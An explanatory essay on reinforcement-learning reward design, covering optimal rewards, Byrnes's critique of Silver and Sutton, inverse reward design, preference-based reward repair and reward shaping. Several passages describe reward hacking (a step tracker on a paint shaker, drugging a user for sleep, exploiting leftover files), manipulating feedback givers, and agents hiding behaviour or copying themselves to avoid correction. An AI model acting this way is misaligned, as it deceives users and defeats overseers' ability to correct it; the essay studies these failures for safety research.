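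Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto gave the idea a formal definition in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), and later developed it with Jonathan Sorg as the *optimal reward problem*. It separates two functions that most work on reinforcement learning treats as one. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole history by the designer's standards. A reward function r is what the agent learns from. For a given kind of agent and a given range of environments, the optimal reward is

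r* = the candidate r that gives the highest expected F when the agent learns from r

If the candidates include F, r* can never do worse than F, because the designer could always choose F. r* can do better when the agent has limited time or ability. One of the 2009 experiments placed an agent in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the fitness function counted only the time it spent not hungry. The best reward nevertheless gave the agent credit for not being thirsty. Because drinking was a step towards eating, the agent learned sooner with this reward than it could from rare meals alone.

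Sorg, Singh and Lewis explained the effect in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). A well-chosen reward makes up for an agent's limits, such as a short planning horizon. An agent without limits would gain nothing from a substitute reward, since no policy can score higher on F than one that maximizes F. The researchers also built a method that adjusts the reward in small steps while the agent runs, which is close to an outer loop that never stops.

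This work supports part of the Silver and Sutton proposal. Weekly satisfaction is a rare and late signal, like the meal, while sleep is measurable every night, so a policy may well learn faster from sleep. But in the grid experiment, F was a formula in the researchers' program that the agent could not change, whereas an agent that talks to a user every day could influence the satisfaction the user reports. The theory also suggests that more capable agents need substitutes less, which would make it tempting to train them directly on the reports.

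### Byrnes's objection to the whole family of rewards

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but argues that the proposed reward would make such an AI dangerous. He interprets the design as a small learning system inside the reward function. This system sets perhaps 100 weights on signals such as body mass index or company profits, based on whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He calls the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every reward in that range leads to dangerous behaviour, a better method of choosing among them would not make the AI safe.

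His examples come from the fitness assistant. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could take the tracker off the user's wrist and attach it to a paint shaker. One rewarded for sleep could drug the user. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. If the goal were for the user to learn Spanish, it could bribe or threaten the examiner.

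In the invented example, a shaker that produced 40,000 steps a day, with sleep and heart rate as in the moderate plan, would score 43.5 points under the new weights, compared with 31.9 for actually following the moderate plan. The outer loop could respond by setting the weight on steps to zero. The agent could then raise its reward by recommending sedatives for longer sleep or beta blockers for a lower heart rate. Setting those weights to zero as well would leave no reward, so no weighting of the three readings is safe for an agent that can do all these things.

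The objection is weaker against the design that Silver and Sutton describe, because a neural network can represent many more rewards than a weighted sum. It could count steps only when the heart rate rises with them. Byrnes expects a more elaborate reward to change how the agent cheats without ending the cheating, and invites anyone who disagrees to write down a reward function so that he can find the flaw. That is reasonable, but finding flaws in a series of examples wouldn't prove that every reward in a large family is bad. Byrnes also thinks that a reward function that would make a powerful agent care about people probably exists. If a broad enough network could represent it, user feedback would still have to lead the outer loop to it.

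### Influencing the person who gives the feedback

Feedback could misdirect the outer loop if the agent can affect what users report. Byrnes argues that an agent whose reward includes human feedback can score higher by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing people so that they show more signs of happiness and fewer signs of distress. The argument applies most directly to the version in the footnote, where reported satisfaction is the agent's overall objective.

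In the strict two-loop version, the policy's reward comes from steps, sleep and heart rate, not from the user's rating. The outer loop can still favour manipulation, even if the agent doesn't plan it. For example, one set of weights might produce an assistant that lets the user sleep, while another produces one that keeps up the dawn runs and says every evening that exhaustion proves the programme is working. If the user rates both 4 out of 5, the ratings give no reason to prefer the first. The proposal's reward network also takes the conversation with the user as input, so it could learn to reward thanks and praise directly.

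Before this exchange, researchers had raised the general problem of agents interfering with the channel through which they receive their reward. Michael Cohen discusses it in an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and wrote a paper on it with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. A person who reports satisfaction after misleading encouragement also gives a wrong signal, so the problem doesn't require force or great intelligence.

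### Correcting the reward too late

Silver and Sutton present the adjustable reward as a safety benefit. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. With an adjustable reward, they argue, signs of human concern could change the goal before the paperclips use up the Earth's resources. People already do something similar when they set targets for each other and revise them after someone games the system. Silver and Sutton add that an adjustable reward gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

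Byrnes compares the plan with current practice, in which developers train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by going in circles while its boat was on fire, and a developer could fix this by adding rewards for passing checkpoints along the course. Byrnes expects this method to work until agents become good enough planners to treat correction as an obstacle. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to change its goal could hide its behaviour or copy itself to another computer.

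In the fitness example, the first weights make hard training worth 28 points a day and moderate training 23.5. An assistant still maximizing the first reward would lose 4.5 points a day if the user's complaint changed the weights. If it can foresee this, it has an incentive to prevent the complaint, perhaps by suggesting strong coffee shortly before the weekly rating. An agent would do this only if it planned beyond the next update, knew how the update works, and judged the future by its present reward. Training that scores only short, separate attempts gives an agent little reason to do any of this.

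Byrnes describes another problem, which would remain even if the reward were right. Many agents choose between plans using a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring, and this estimate can be wrong for a plan unlike anything in training. The real reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted. That is soon enough when the agent tries a bad plan during training, but too late if it has already copied itself elsewhere.

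Limiting the agent to short-term goals would reduce the danger. Researchers at DeepMind have studied one such method, MONA, in which the agent learns from a person's approval of each step instead of from the distant results of its actions. That approval is a form of prejudgement, and it keeps the agent from learning long strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Silver and Sutton want to remove the ceiling that prejudgement imposes, but here it serves as a safety measure. Byrnes considers the method too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it.

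### What Silver and Sutton have said in reply

Silver discussed the proposal on DeepMind's podcast in April 2025. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an AI which minimized her resting heart rate would do best by bringing it to zero. Silver answered that people could report discomfort and that the system would then shift to another combination of signals. He also said that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers" and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. Relying on reports of discomfort works if the heart rate falls slowly enough for the user to complain. Byrnes quotes Silver's remarks and objects that an agent could also manipulate signals of distress and happiness.

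Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered. Sutton's public talks mostly dispute how worried people should be. In one talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton said threatening AIs "don't even exist yet" and asked whether people were projecting their fear onto something unfamiliar. Byrnes responds that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is itself an attempt to predict how future AIs will behave from the way they learn. Sutton told a conference in September 2025 that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Even if that is true, an agent could still gain by deceiving its user.

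Sutton also disagrees, more fundamentally, with the aim of permanent human control. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a 2023 event in Toronto that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Someone who holds this view has less reason to see an agent that resists correction as a failure. But Sutton's proposal with Silver promises to correct misaligned rewards, so Byrnes is holding it to its own standard.

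### Present systems and stronger ones

The first two objections already apply in milder forms. A coding model that splits its work into artificially small functions is exploiting a measured signal, and models that learn from ratings can learn to flatter. A company that adjusted its reward weights by user satisfaction today would have to watch for both, but its developers could inspect the model, change the reward and train again. They would lose that option only with agents able to evade correction, which Byrnes places in the future. He does mention deceptive behaviour by OpenAI's o3 as a possible warning sign, and fears that companies will train such signs away and then believe they have solved the problem.

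Byrnes exempts current language models from his worst predictions. They first learn to imitate a large amount of human writing, and he thinks they get most of their behaviour from it, including ordinary decency. In a comment under his post, he wrote that developers could teach a model like o3 not to lie or cheat flagrantly in the same way they teach it to get mathematics right. His reassurance depends on imitation remaining the main source of a model's behaviour, so it weakens as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that failures of this kind will return in a later type of AI because its reward function will be written in code, not natural language. That distinction is already partly unclear because language models now grade work against written criteria, though a policy can learn to exploit such a grader too.

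Silver is now trying to build the kind of system that Byrnes has in mind. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." and says the agent will learn from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". Without imitation, the agent would not inherit the human habits that reassure Byrnes about language models. It would also have no users to report exhaustion unless the designers included them in its world.

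Sutton has cofounded another company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. The same reasoning applies to a reward function. Weights that suit the user in spring may be wrong after an injury in autumn, so the user would have to keep reporting for as long as they use the assistant.

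## How can people correct a reward function that is wrong?

Changing the weights on steps and sleep could fix the fitness assistant's reward because the right plan scored highest under some choice of weights. Many faulty rewards need more than new weights, because the signals may leave something out or the policy may have found a way to score well without doing the task. Somebody then has to notice the behaviour and work out what to change.

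### Watching, editing and retraining

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a test-based reward that failed during training. Cursor needed harder programming tasks for its model Composer 2.5, so it had an agent delete features from working projects, then asked the model to write them again and used the features' existing tests as the reward. As the model improved, it sometimes recovered information about the missing code from files left behind by the deletion, instead of working it out. Cursor discovered this with automated monitoring tools.

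The tests were a reasonable check here, and the problem was the leftover files. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes leaky environments like this one, where developers should fix the bug or enforce a missing rule, from flawed rewards, where they should change what earns points. It describes the boundary as fuzzy. One flawed reward is the average speed of cars on a motorway. Self-driving cars can increase it by blocking an on-ramp, because the traffic already on the motorway then keeps moving at full speed. DeepMind (2020) points out that the learning algorithm isn't at fault for this kind of behaviour. A better algorithm would probably discover the blockade sooner.

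Designers usually respond by watching the policy, editing the reward and training again. Mathewson (2024) describes in *The Reward Problem* how Sony AI did this with an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. The agent earned points for progress around the track, and it learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough rather than risk a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking. A simpler reward leaves less to get wrong, but it can be hard to learn from. When OpenAI trained an agent for the game Dota only on wins and losses, the agent learned about ten times more slowly than with a detailed reward that expert players had helped write.

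Developers can also leave the reward function unchanged and penalise attempts in which they detect cheating, though this misses any cheating they don't detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares this remedy with others, using a small language model that can overwrite its own tests.

People commonly edit reward functions by hand, and even experts often get them wrong. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 experts, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for a version of the grid in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Each expert chose four reward values, one for every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. When the food and water were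 in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the final rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47 per cent did when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, -0.35 for being thirsty only and -1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 points at every step, while walking to the food risks thirst on the way. Of the experts, 83 per cent chose numbers by asking how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how the points would add up over time.

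The experts' edits also suited some learning algorithms better than others. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had tried another reward that performed much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward that a designer has adjusted while watching one agent may therefore need more editing when the algorithm changes.

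Comparisons can replace some of this adjustment. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes that designers first list the outcomes that matter and then use people's choices to narrow down the weights. In the earlier example of patches A and C, if a developer prefers the short patch to the fast one, the penalty per added line must be above about 0.018. Each further choice can rule out more values. But the method can only weigh outcomes on the list.

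### Reading a reward as evidence of what its author wanted

Many of the experts' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way for agents to allow for such mistakes. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind, and stays uncertain about everything else.

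In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. None of the maps she tests it on contains lava, so she doesn't think about lava when she writes the reward. When the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well on their own test maps:

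P(written reward, given a true reward) is proportional to exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected true reward, on the test maps, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. β represents how good a designer the agent assumes Alice to be. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward Alice wrote.

Suppose three candidates for the true reward assign the same points to dirt, grass and the target, but assign a lava square -10, 0 or +10 points. No path on Alice's maps touches lava, so every path has the same value under all three candidates, and her written reward is equally good evidence for each. If they started out equally likely, each still has a probability of one third. A candidate that assigned more points to grass than to dirt would become less likely, because the behaviour her reward produces avoids grass.

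The agent still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 points and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes nine steps and crosses none.

| Route | Lava worth -10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through lava | 5 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
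| Detour | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

An agent that maximises average reward across the reward functions it considers possible would walk through the lava, as if it were certain of its reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

In simulated grids, the robot touched lava in fewer runs with this method than when it followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on another, and when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw numbers describing each square. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the robot then had to infer a reward for the raw numbers from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

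The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected agents would eventually have to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. A follow-up paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), presents a method that lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them by the same kind of inference. A reward that works in only one environment is still useful evidence of what the designer wants.

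Inverse reward design depends on the written reward working in the environment it was written for. Booth and colleagues think their results support the approach, because so many experts wrote rewards that worked only in some layouts. But the speed reward fails on the motorway it was designed for. An agent that assumed the reward was roughly right there would infer that the designer wanted the blockade. Someone has to see the blockade and object to it to correct that mistake.

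### Adding a learned correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect such objections as comparisons and use them to learn a correction term. They call the method Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. It keeps the original proxy reward and adds to it:

corrected reward = proxy reward + correction

The correction is a neural network that takes in one step of a trajectory (the situation, the action and the next situation) and returns a number. Its output starts at zero, so the first policy trains on the proxy alone. In principle the formula can express any reward, because the correction can equal any difference between the proxy and the true reward.

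PBRR also needs a *reference policy* to provide behaviour for comparison. This could be a policy already in use or one that imitates a few human demonstrations. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward, then records several attempts by that policy and the same number by the reference policy. A person then compares every attempt from one group with every attempt from the other. PBRR trains a new correction on the comparisons from this round and all earlier ones.

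If the proxy reward function rewards undesirable behaviour, a policy trained on it will probably behave that way often, and comparing its behaviour with ordinary behaviour will reveal the problem. Comparing two attempts by the same policy may reveal little, because both may have the same problem.

### The three parts of the loss

Suppose the speed reward gives 10 to an attempt that blocks the on-ramp and 8 to an attempt that lets cars merge. The Bradley–Terry model, which converts score differences into probabilities, then predicts a 1/(1 + exp(-2)), or 0.88, chance that a person prefers blocking, but the person prefers merging. If the correction adds -4 to the blocking attempt's score, that score falls to 6 and the predicted chance falls to 0.12.

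Other corrections would fit the person's answer equally well. Adding 4 to the merging attempt gives 10 against 12, and so does the same thing to the probability. So does subtracting 2 from one and adding 2 to the other. PBRR chooses between them with a loss (the quantity that training reduces) made of three parts:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (squared corrections where the proxy was right) + λ₂ × (squared corrections to preferred attempts where the proxy was wrong)

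The prediction error is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the person's choice. The correction reduces it from 2.13 to 0.13.

The second part of the loss covers pairs that the original proxy ranked the same way the person did. If the person prefers a merge that scores 8 to a crash that scores 1, the proxy already has the order right. Any correction to either score adds to the loss, so the scores stay close to 8 and 1.

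For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the third part penalises only corrections to the preferred attempt. Adding 4 to merging incurs a penalty of 16λ₂, adding 2 to merging and subtracting 2 from blocking incurs 4λ₂, and subtracting 4 from blocking incurs none. Training therefore tends to lower the score of the bad attempt. This suits rewards that are too high for some behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common cause of reward hacking. They reduce both λs as agreeing pairs accumulate, so that enough evidence can still raise a score that was too low.

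Lowering the score for blocking and raising the score for merging have different effects on what the policy tries next. For example, the cars could drive a third way, slowing down early to leave gaps. The person would like this best, but nobody has compared it with anything yet, and its proxy score is 9. If the score for blocking drops to 6, the next policy will leave gaps, because 9 is now the highest score. If the score for merging had risen to 12 instead, the next policy would copy the reference policy's merging and might never try leaving gaps.

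Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that far fewer comparisons can be needed in a simple case with one choice among n actions. If the proxy ranks one bad action first and the truly best action second, a single comparison can be enough. With randomly chosen pairs and the same update rule, finding the bad action takes n/2 comparisons on average, or 50 for 100 actions.

They also describe a case in which the method stops too early. Suppose closing one lane upstream would be better still but scores only 5 under the proxy. Once the policy has learned to leave gaps, the person prefers its driving to the reference policy's, and the proxy also scores it higher. The comparisons then lead to no further correction, so the policy never tries closing the lane.

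### Tests on four flawed rewards

The researchers tested PBRR in four simulated environments that earlier work had used to study reward hacking. Each environment has a proxy reward and a true reward, and the researchers used the true reward, instead of a person, to generate the comparisons.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Behaviour it produces | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
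| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdown even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Neglect of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Grid world with tomato plants | Counts plants as watered if the agent stands at a sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

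The researchers compared PBRR with five main alternatives. One trained on the unchanged proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch through comparisons, and two learned a correction with the standard loss. In each pair, one method used the same kind of penalty and the other didn't. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best form of penalty for these alternatives, an advantage that a real user wouldn't have.

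After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every competitor except in the traffic environment, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end of the comparison budget, it had matched or beaten every competitor and outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. It was also steadier in three of them. Some competitors got worse with more comparisons, so a user without access to the true reward would have trouble knowing when to stop.

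The grid world suggests why. The method that learned from scratch received about 1,800 comparisons, and in many of them the preferred attempt visited more tomato plants. It learned to reward standing on a tomato square, so its policy stayed on one, even though the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. The standard correction method also failed. It compared only the policy's own trips to the sprinkler, raised the reward for the few plants along the way, and never explored the rest of the grid.

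These results originally came from three independent training runs per method, which is few when results vary so much from run to run. The researchers later added six runs for PBRR and the four competitors that learn from comparisons, though with fewer rounds outside the grid world. In every environment except traffic, PBRR significantly beat each competitor in at least one round. This is a lenient standard, since every additional round is another chance to find a difference. From the second round onwards, PBRR's typical result was at least as good as every competitor's in all four environments, which is more convincing.

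### Which parts of the method matter

When the researchers replaced the three-part loss with the standard one, PBRR became less stable and scored lower in all four environments. In the grid world, the reference policy watered only three plants. The standard loss gave its moves a high reward because people preferred its attempts to those that used the sprinkler, so the new policy copied it and ignored the other plants. The other correction methods, when given the three-part loss, were as efficient as PBRR only in the traffic environment, so the choice of comparisons matters as well as the loss.

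Removing just one of the two added parts of the loss hurt results only in the pandemic and insulin environments. Protecting correct rankings mattered more in the pandemic environment, while avoiding reward increases for preferred attempts mattered more in the insulin one.

The quality of the reference policy made surprisingly little difference. PBRR performed about as well with a random one, which suggests that the comparisons mainly need to show behaviour that differs from the current policy's. But when the proxy reward was a randomly initialised network, PBRR did not come close to the best performance in the grid world, and the researchers suggest learning a reward from scratch in that situation.

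PBRR also worked with proxies that scored good behaviour too low, such as one that penalised visits to three of the nine tomato plants. It needed more comparisons in these cases, as expected, because its loss is biased towards lowering scores.

### What the proofs guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, for the version used in the experiments, a policy that is the same in two successive rounds performs at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward.

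Because the policy is optimal for the corrected reward, each of its attempts comes at least as close to ideal behaviour, judged by that reward, as any attempt by the reference policy. If the corrected reward agrees with the person on every pair compared, and the comparisons include every pair of attempts the two policies could produce, then the person must also find each of the policy's attempts at least as good as any of the reference policy's. The policy's average is therefore at least as good as the reference policy's.

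The proof requires error-free answers based on how far each attempt falls short of the best possible behaviour, but the simulated people in the experiments gave noisy answers based on total reward and saw only a sample of attempts. The proof also doesn't show that the policy will settle or that it will be close to the best. With a random reference policy, it guarantees only that the result is no worse than random behaviour.

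A second proof concerns a variant that sometimes explores other pairs of policies, chosen because the comparisons so far give little information about them. The proof assumes that a trajectory's true value is a weighted sum of known features. It shows that the variant's total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round roughly halves after four times as many rounds. The variant behaved as predicted in three environments with six states each, but the researchers did not use it in the four larger environments because its calculations are impractical there.

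### Simulated judges and longer training

The researchers simulated the comparisons because asking experts for so many would have cost too much. This is a serious limit for a method meant to save human effort. At a minute each, the 6,241 comparisons in one pandemic round would take a person about 104 hours. But they involve only 158 different attempts, 79 from each policy, so a consistent judge could do much less work by ranking the attempts and inferring most of the comparisons from the ranking.

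Real people would also make different mistakes from simulated judges. In the grid world, PBRR coped with slightly noisier answers but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which would reduce a judge's accuracy on a given pair from, for example, 90 per cent to 75 per cent. These errors are random, whereas most real judges might make the same mistake, such as overlooking a slow decline in a simulated patient's health.

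The researchers also used extra information to choose the networks' sizes and learning rates, since the comparisons they relied on included attempts by a policy trained on the true reward. They did this both for learning from scratch and for learning corrections, so it probably doesn't explain PBRR's lead. But somebody with a new problem would have to make these choices without such a policy.

A repaired reward can also fail during longer training. The researchers trained new policies on the finished rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. Longer training probably led it to behaviour that no comparison had covered, where the corrected reward was still too high. The researchers recommend training for no longer than during the repair. A developer who wants to train longer could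 collect new comparisons along the way.

### When the first guess already points the right way

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, and reports much better results with the standard loss than Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found. Most of its tasks are for robots, such as pressing a button or opening a door. A typical starting reward is the negative of the distance from the robot's hand to the object. This reward doesn't describe the whole task, but a robot that follows it ends up near the object, where comparisons between its attempts are informative.

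The correction network takes the starting reward's value as an input and can raise or lower the reward at each step by at most 1. In the button task, Cao and colleagues compared this method with ones that learned the reward from scratch. Both approaches could do well with 50 comparisons per round. With five, the success rate of learning from scratch fell below 60 per cent, while correcting a reward written by hand or by GPT-5 still gave at least 85 per cent.

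Mistaken answers had an even larger effect. When 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, learning from scratch succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts, while correcting a handwritten reward succeeded in 99 per cent. When 15 per cent were wrong, the success rates fell to 2 per cent and 46 per cent. Starting from a handwritten reward appears to protect against some errors, but not many.

Unlike Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Cao and colleagues also tested the method with real people. Five volunteers made a total of 400 comparisons between clips of a simulated window-opening task. The corrected reward led to faster learning and a higher success rate than learning from scratch. However, the screen showed a total reward for each clip, so the volunteers may not have relied entirely on their own judgment. In another test, with simulated comparisons, the researchers transferred the trained policies to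 a physical robot arm. After 600,000 training steps on the hardest of three tasks, the corrected reward gave an 85 per cent success rate, compared with zero for learning from scratch.

The method still reached 100 per cent success when the researchers reversed the sign of the starting reward, which seems to conflict with the idea that this reward must point the right way. But a reversed reward contains the same information as the original, and the correction network receives its value as input, so it can learn that low values are good. The proxies in the grid world and the traffic environment mislead in a different way, by drawing the policy to a place where its attempts all look alike. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this is why the standard correction method worked for robots and failed in their own tests.

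### When repair needs fewer judgments

Repairing a reward function is attractive when it has few errors, because this could take far fewer comparisons than learning the whole function from scratch. Suppose a reward function has 30 weights, each with ten possible values. A comparison has two possible answers, so at best it halves the number of possible reward functions. Finding all 30 weights from scratch therefore takes at least 100 comparisons. If the designer has set 29 of them correctly and we know that only one is wrong, there are 270 possible repairs, and nine comparisons could in principle be enough. Real methods need many more comparisons in both cases.

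Repairing the proxy should therefore require fewer human judgments when it is right about most behaviour and its errors are visible in what the trained policy does. For example, if the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, people comparing the results can see that restrictions continue after infections have fallen. It also helps if the proxy already scores good behaviour fairly highly, so that the policy finds it once bad behaviour no longer scores higher.

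Learning a reward from scratch may be better than correcting the proxy when the proxy contains hardly any information about the task, or when its errors are so widespread that the correction is as complicated as a whole new reward. Learning from scratch can also be competitive when the task is easy to learn from comparisons alone, as the traffic results show.

There are some faults that neither method can fix. A correction based only on test results and running times still has to treat patches A and B alike. When a policy exploits leftover files, as Composer 2.5 did, a correction learned from comparisons might penalise this if the judges noticed it, but deleting the files would be simpler.

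## How are the two signals combined in one training run?

A developer who has both a test suite and a reward model trained on people's judgments gets two results for every patch, but training needs a single number. How to combine them depends on what the human feedback is for. Telling the assistant that it has opened the right file may help it reach a passing patch sooner, but the goal is still to pass the tests. If the developer prefers one passing patch to another, the feedback changes which patch is best.

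### Speeding up learning without changing the goal

When the environment gives a reward only at the end, extra rewards for useful steps along the way can make learning faster. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how it can go wrong. A bicycle has to move along a row of positions to a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point for each move. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. The bicycle can then gain 1 point by going forward and back, and repeat this forever. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in a 1998 simulation, where they rewarded an agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

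Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s (every situation the agent can be in) a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns

bonus = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, and γ = 1 means no discount. If the bicycle's positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still earns 3 extra points, but a backward move now costs 3 extra. Going forward and back adds up to 2 - 4 = -2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added any bonus.

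By the theorem, every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Along a trajectory, the agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, everything cancels except the starting state's potential. The bonus therefore changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, -Φ(start), and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant.

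The ideal potential is the highest total reward the agent can expect from each state, because the bonus then shows at every step whether a move was good. Nobody knows this number in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid where every move subtracts 1 point and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Klassen gives the example of an estimate equal to the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

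Many learning algorithms estimate the total reward that will follow each action. Wiewiora (2011) showed that an agent that receives a potential-based bonus makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no bonus but starts with estimates based on the potentials. Potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates. However, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that can change the best policy.

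The guarantee also means that this kind of bonus cannot convey the developer's preference for patch A. All the assistant's attempts at the tax bug start from the same prompt, so the bonus changes their totals by the same amount, which cancels out when training compares each total with the group's average.

### Guidance from a human trainer

A person's approval rarely has the form of a potential, which assigns a number to every state, because the person is reacting to an action. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of combining such feedback with an environment reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) A person watched the agent and signalled approval or disapproval. The agent learned a model that predicted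 these signals, then used it to help learn from the environment reward. Agents that used both signals collected more reward during learning, and performed better at the end, than agents that used only one.

Two of the options show why the method of combination matters:

shaped reward = environment reward + B × predicted approval

chosen action = the action with the highest (estimated environment reward + B × predicted approval)

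Here B sets how much the approval counts. The shaped reward makes approval part of what the agent learns to value. The other formula uses approval only to choose what the agent tries next, so the agent's estimates still reflect only the environment's rewards. Knox and Stone's later study, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, let people give feedback while the agent was also learning from the environment, and found that steering the choice of action worked better than altering the learning update. This makes sense if trainers make mistakes, because when approval only steers actions, a mistaken "good" may slow the agent down but has no lasting effect on its estimates once B has shrunk to zero.

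Knox and Stone measured success by the environment reward, which they treated as correct by definition. That is reasonable for a task like balancing a pole, but the tests for the tax bug leave out a property the developer wants. Feedback about the missing property has to stay in the reward, so B cannot shrink to zero.

### Adding the scores together

The simplest way to let feedback change the goal is a weighted sum. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question twice. One answer is correct and gets 3 from the reward model, while the other is wrong but well presented and gets 6. Let the reward be

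reward = correctness + 0.5 × score

with correctness equal to 1 or 0. The correct answer earns 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the wrong one earns 0 + 3 = 3, so training favours the wrong answer.

Any weight below one third would put the correct answer first here. But if a wrong answer to another question scores 10 points more than a correct one, the weight must be below 0.1. A very small weight keeps correct answers first in more cases, but it leaves little difference between the rewards for two correct answers, where the developer's taste should count.

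The scores can also grow during training, so a weight that works at the start may fail later. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, using only reward-model scores. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. One point for correctness would hardly matter next to scores that large. The model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent at step 100, and was close to zero by step 150.

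Capping the added score prevents wrong answers from outscoring correct ones. This works if the score always lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is below 1.

### Letting the verifier decide first

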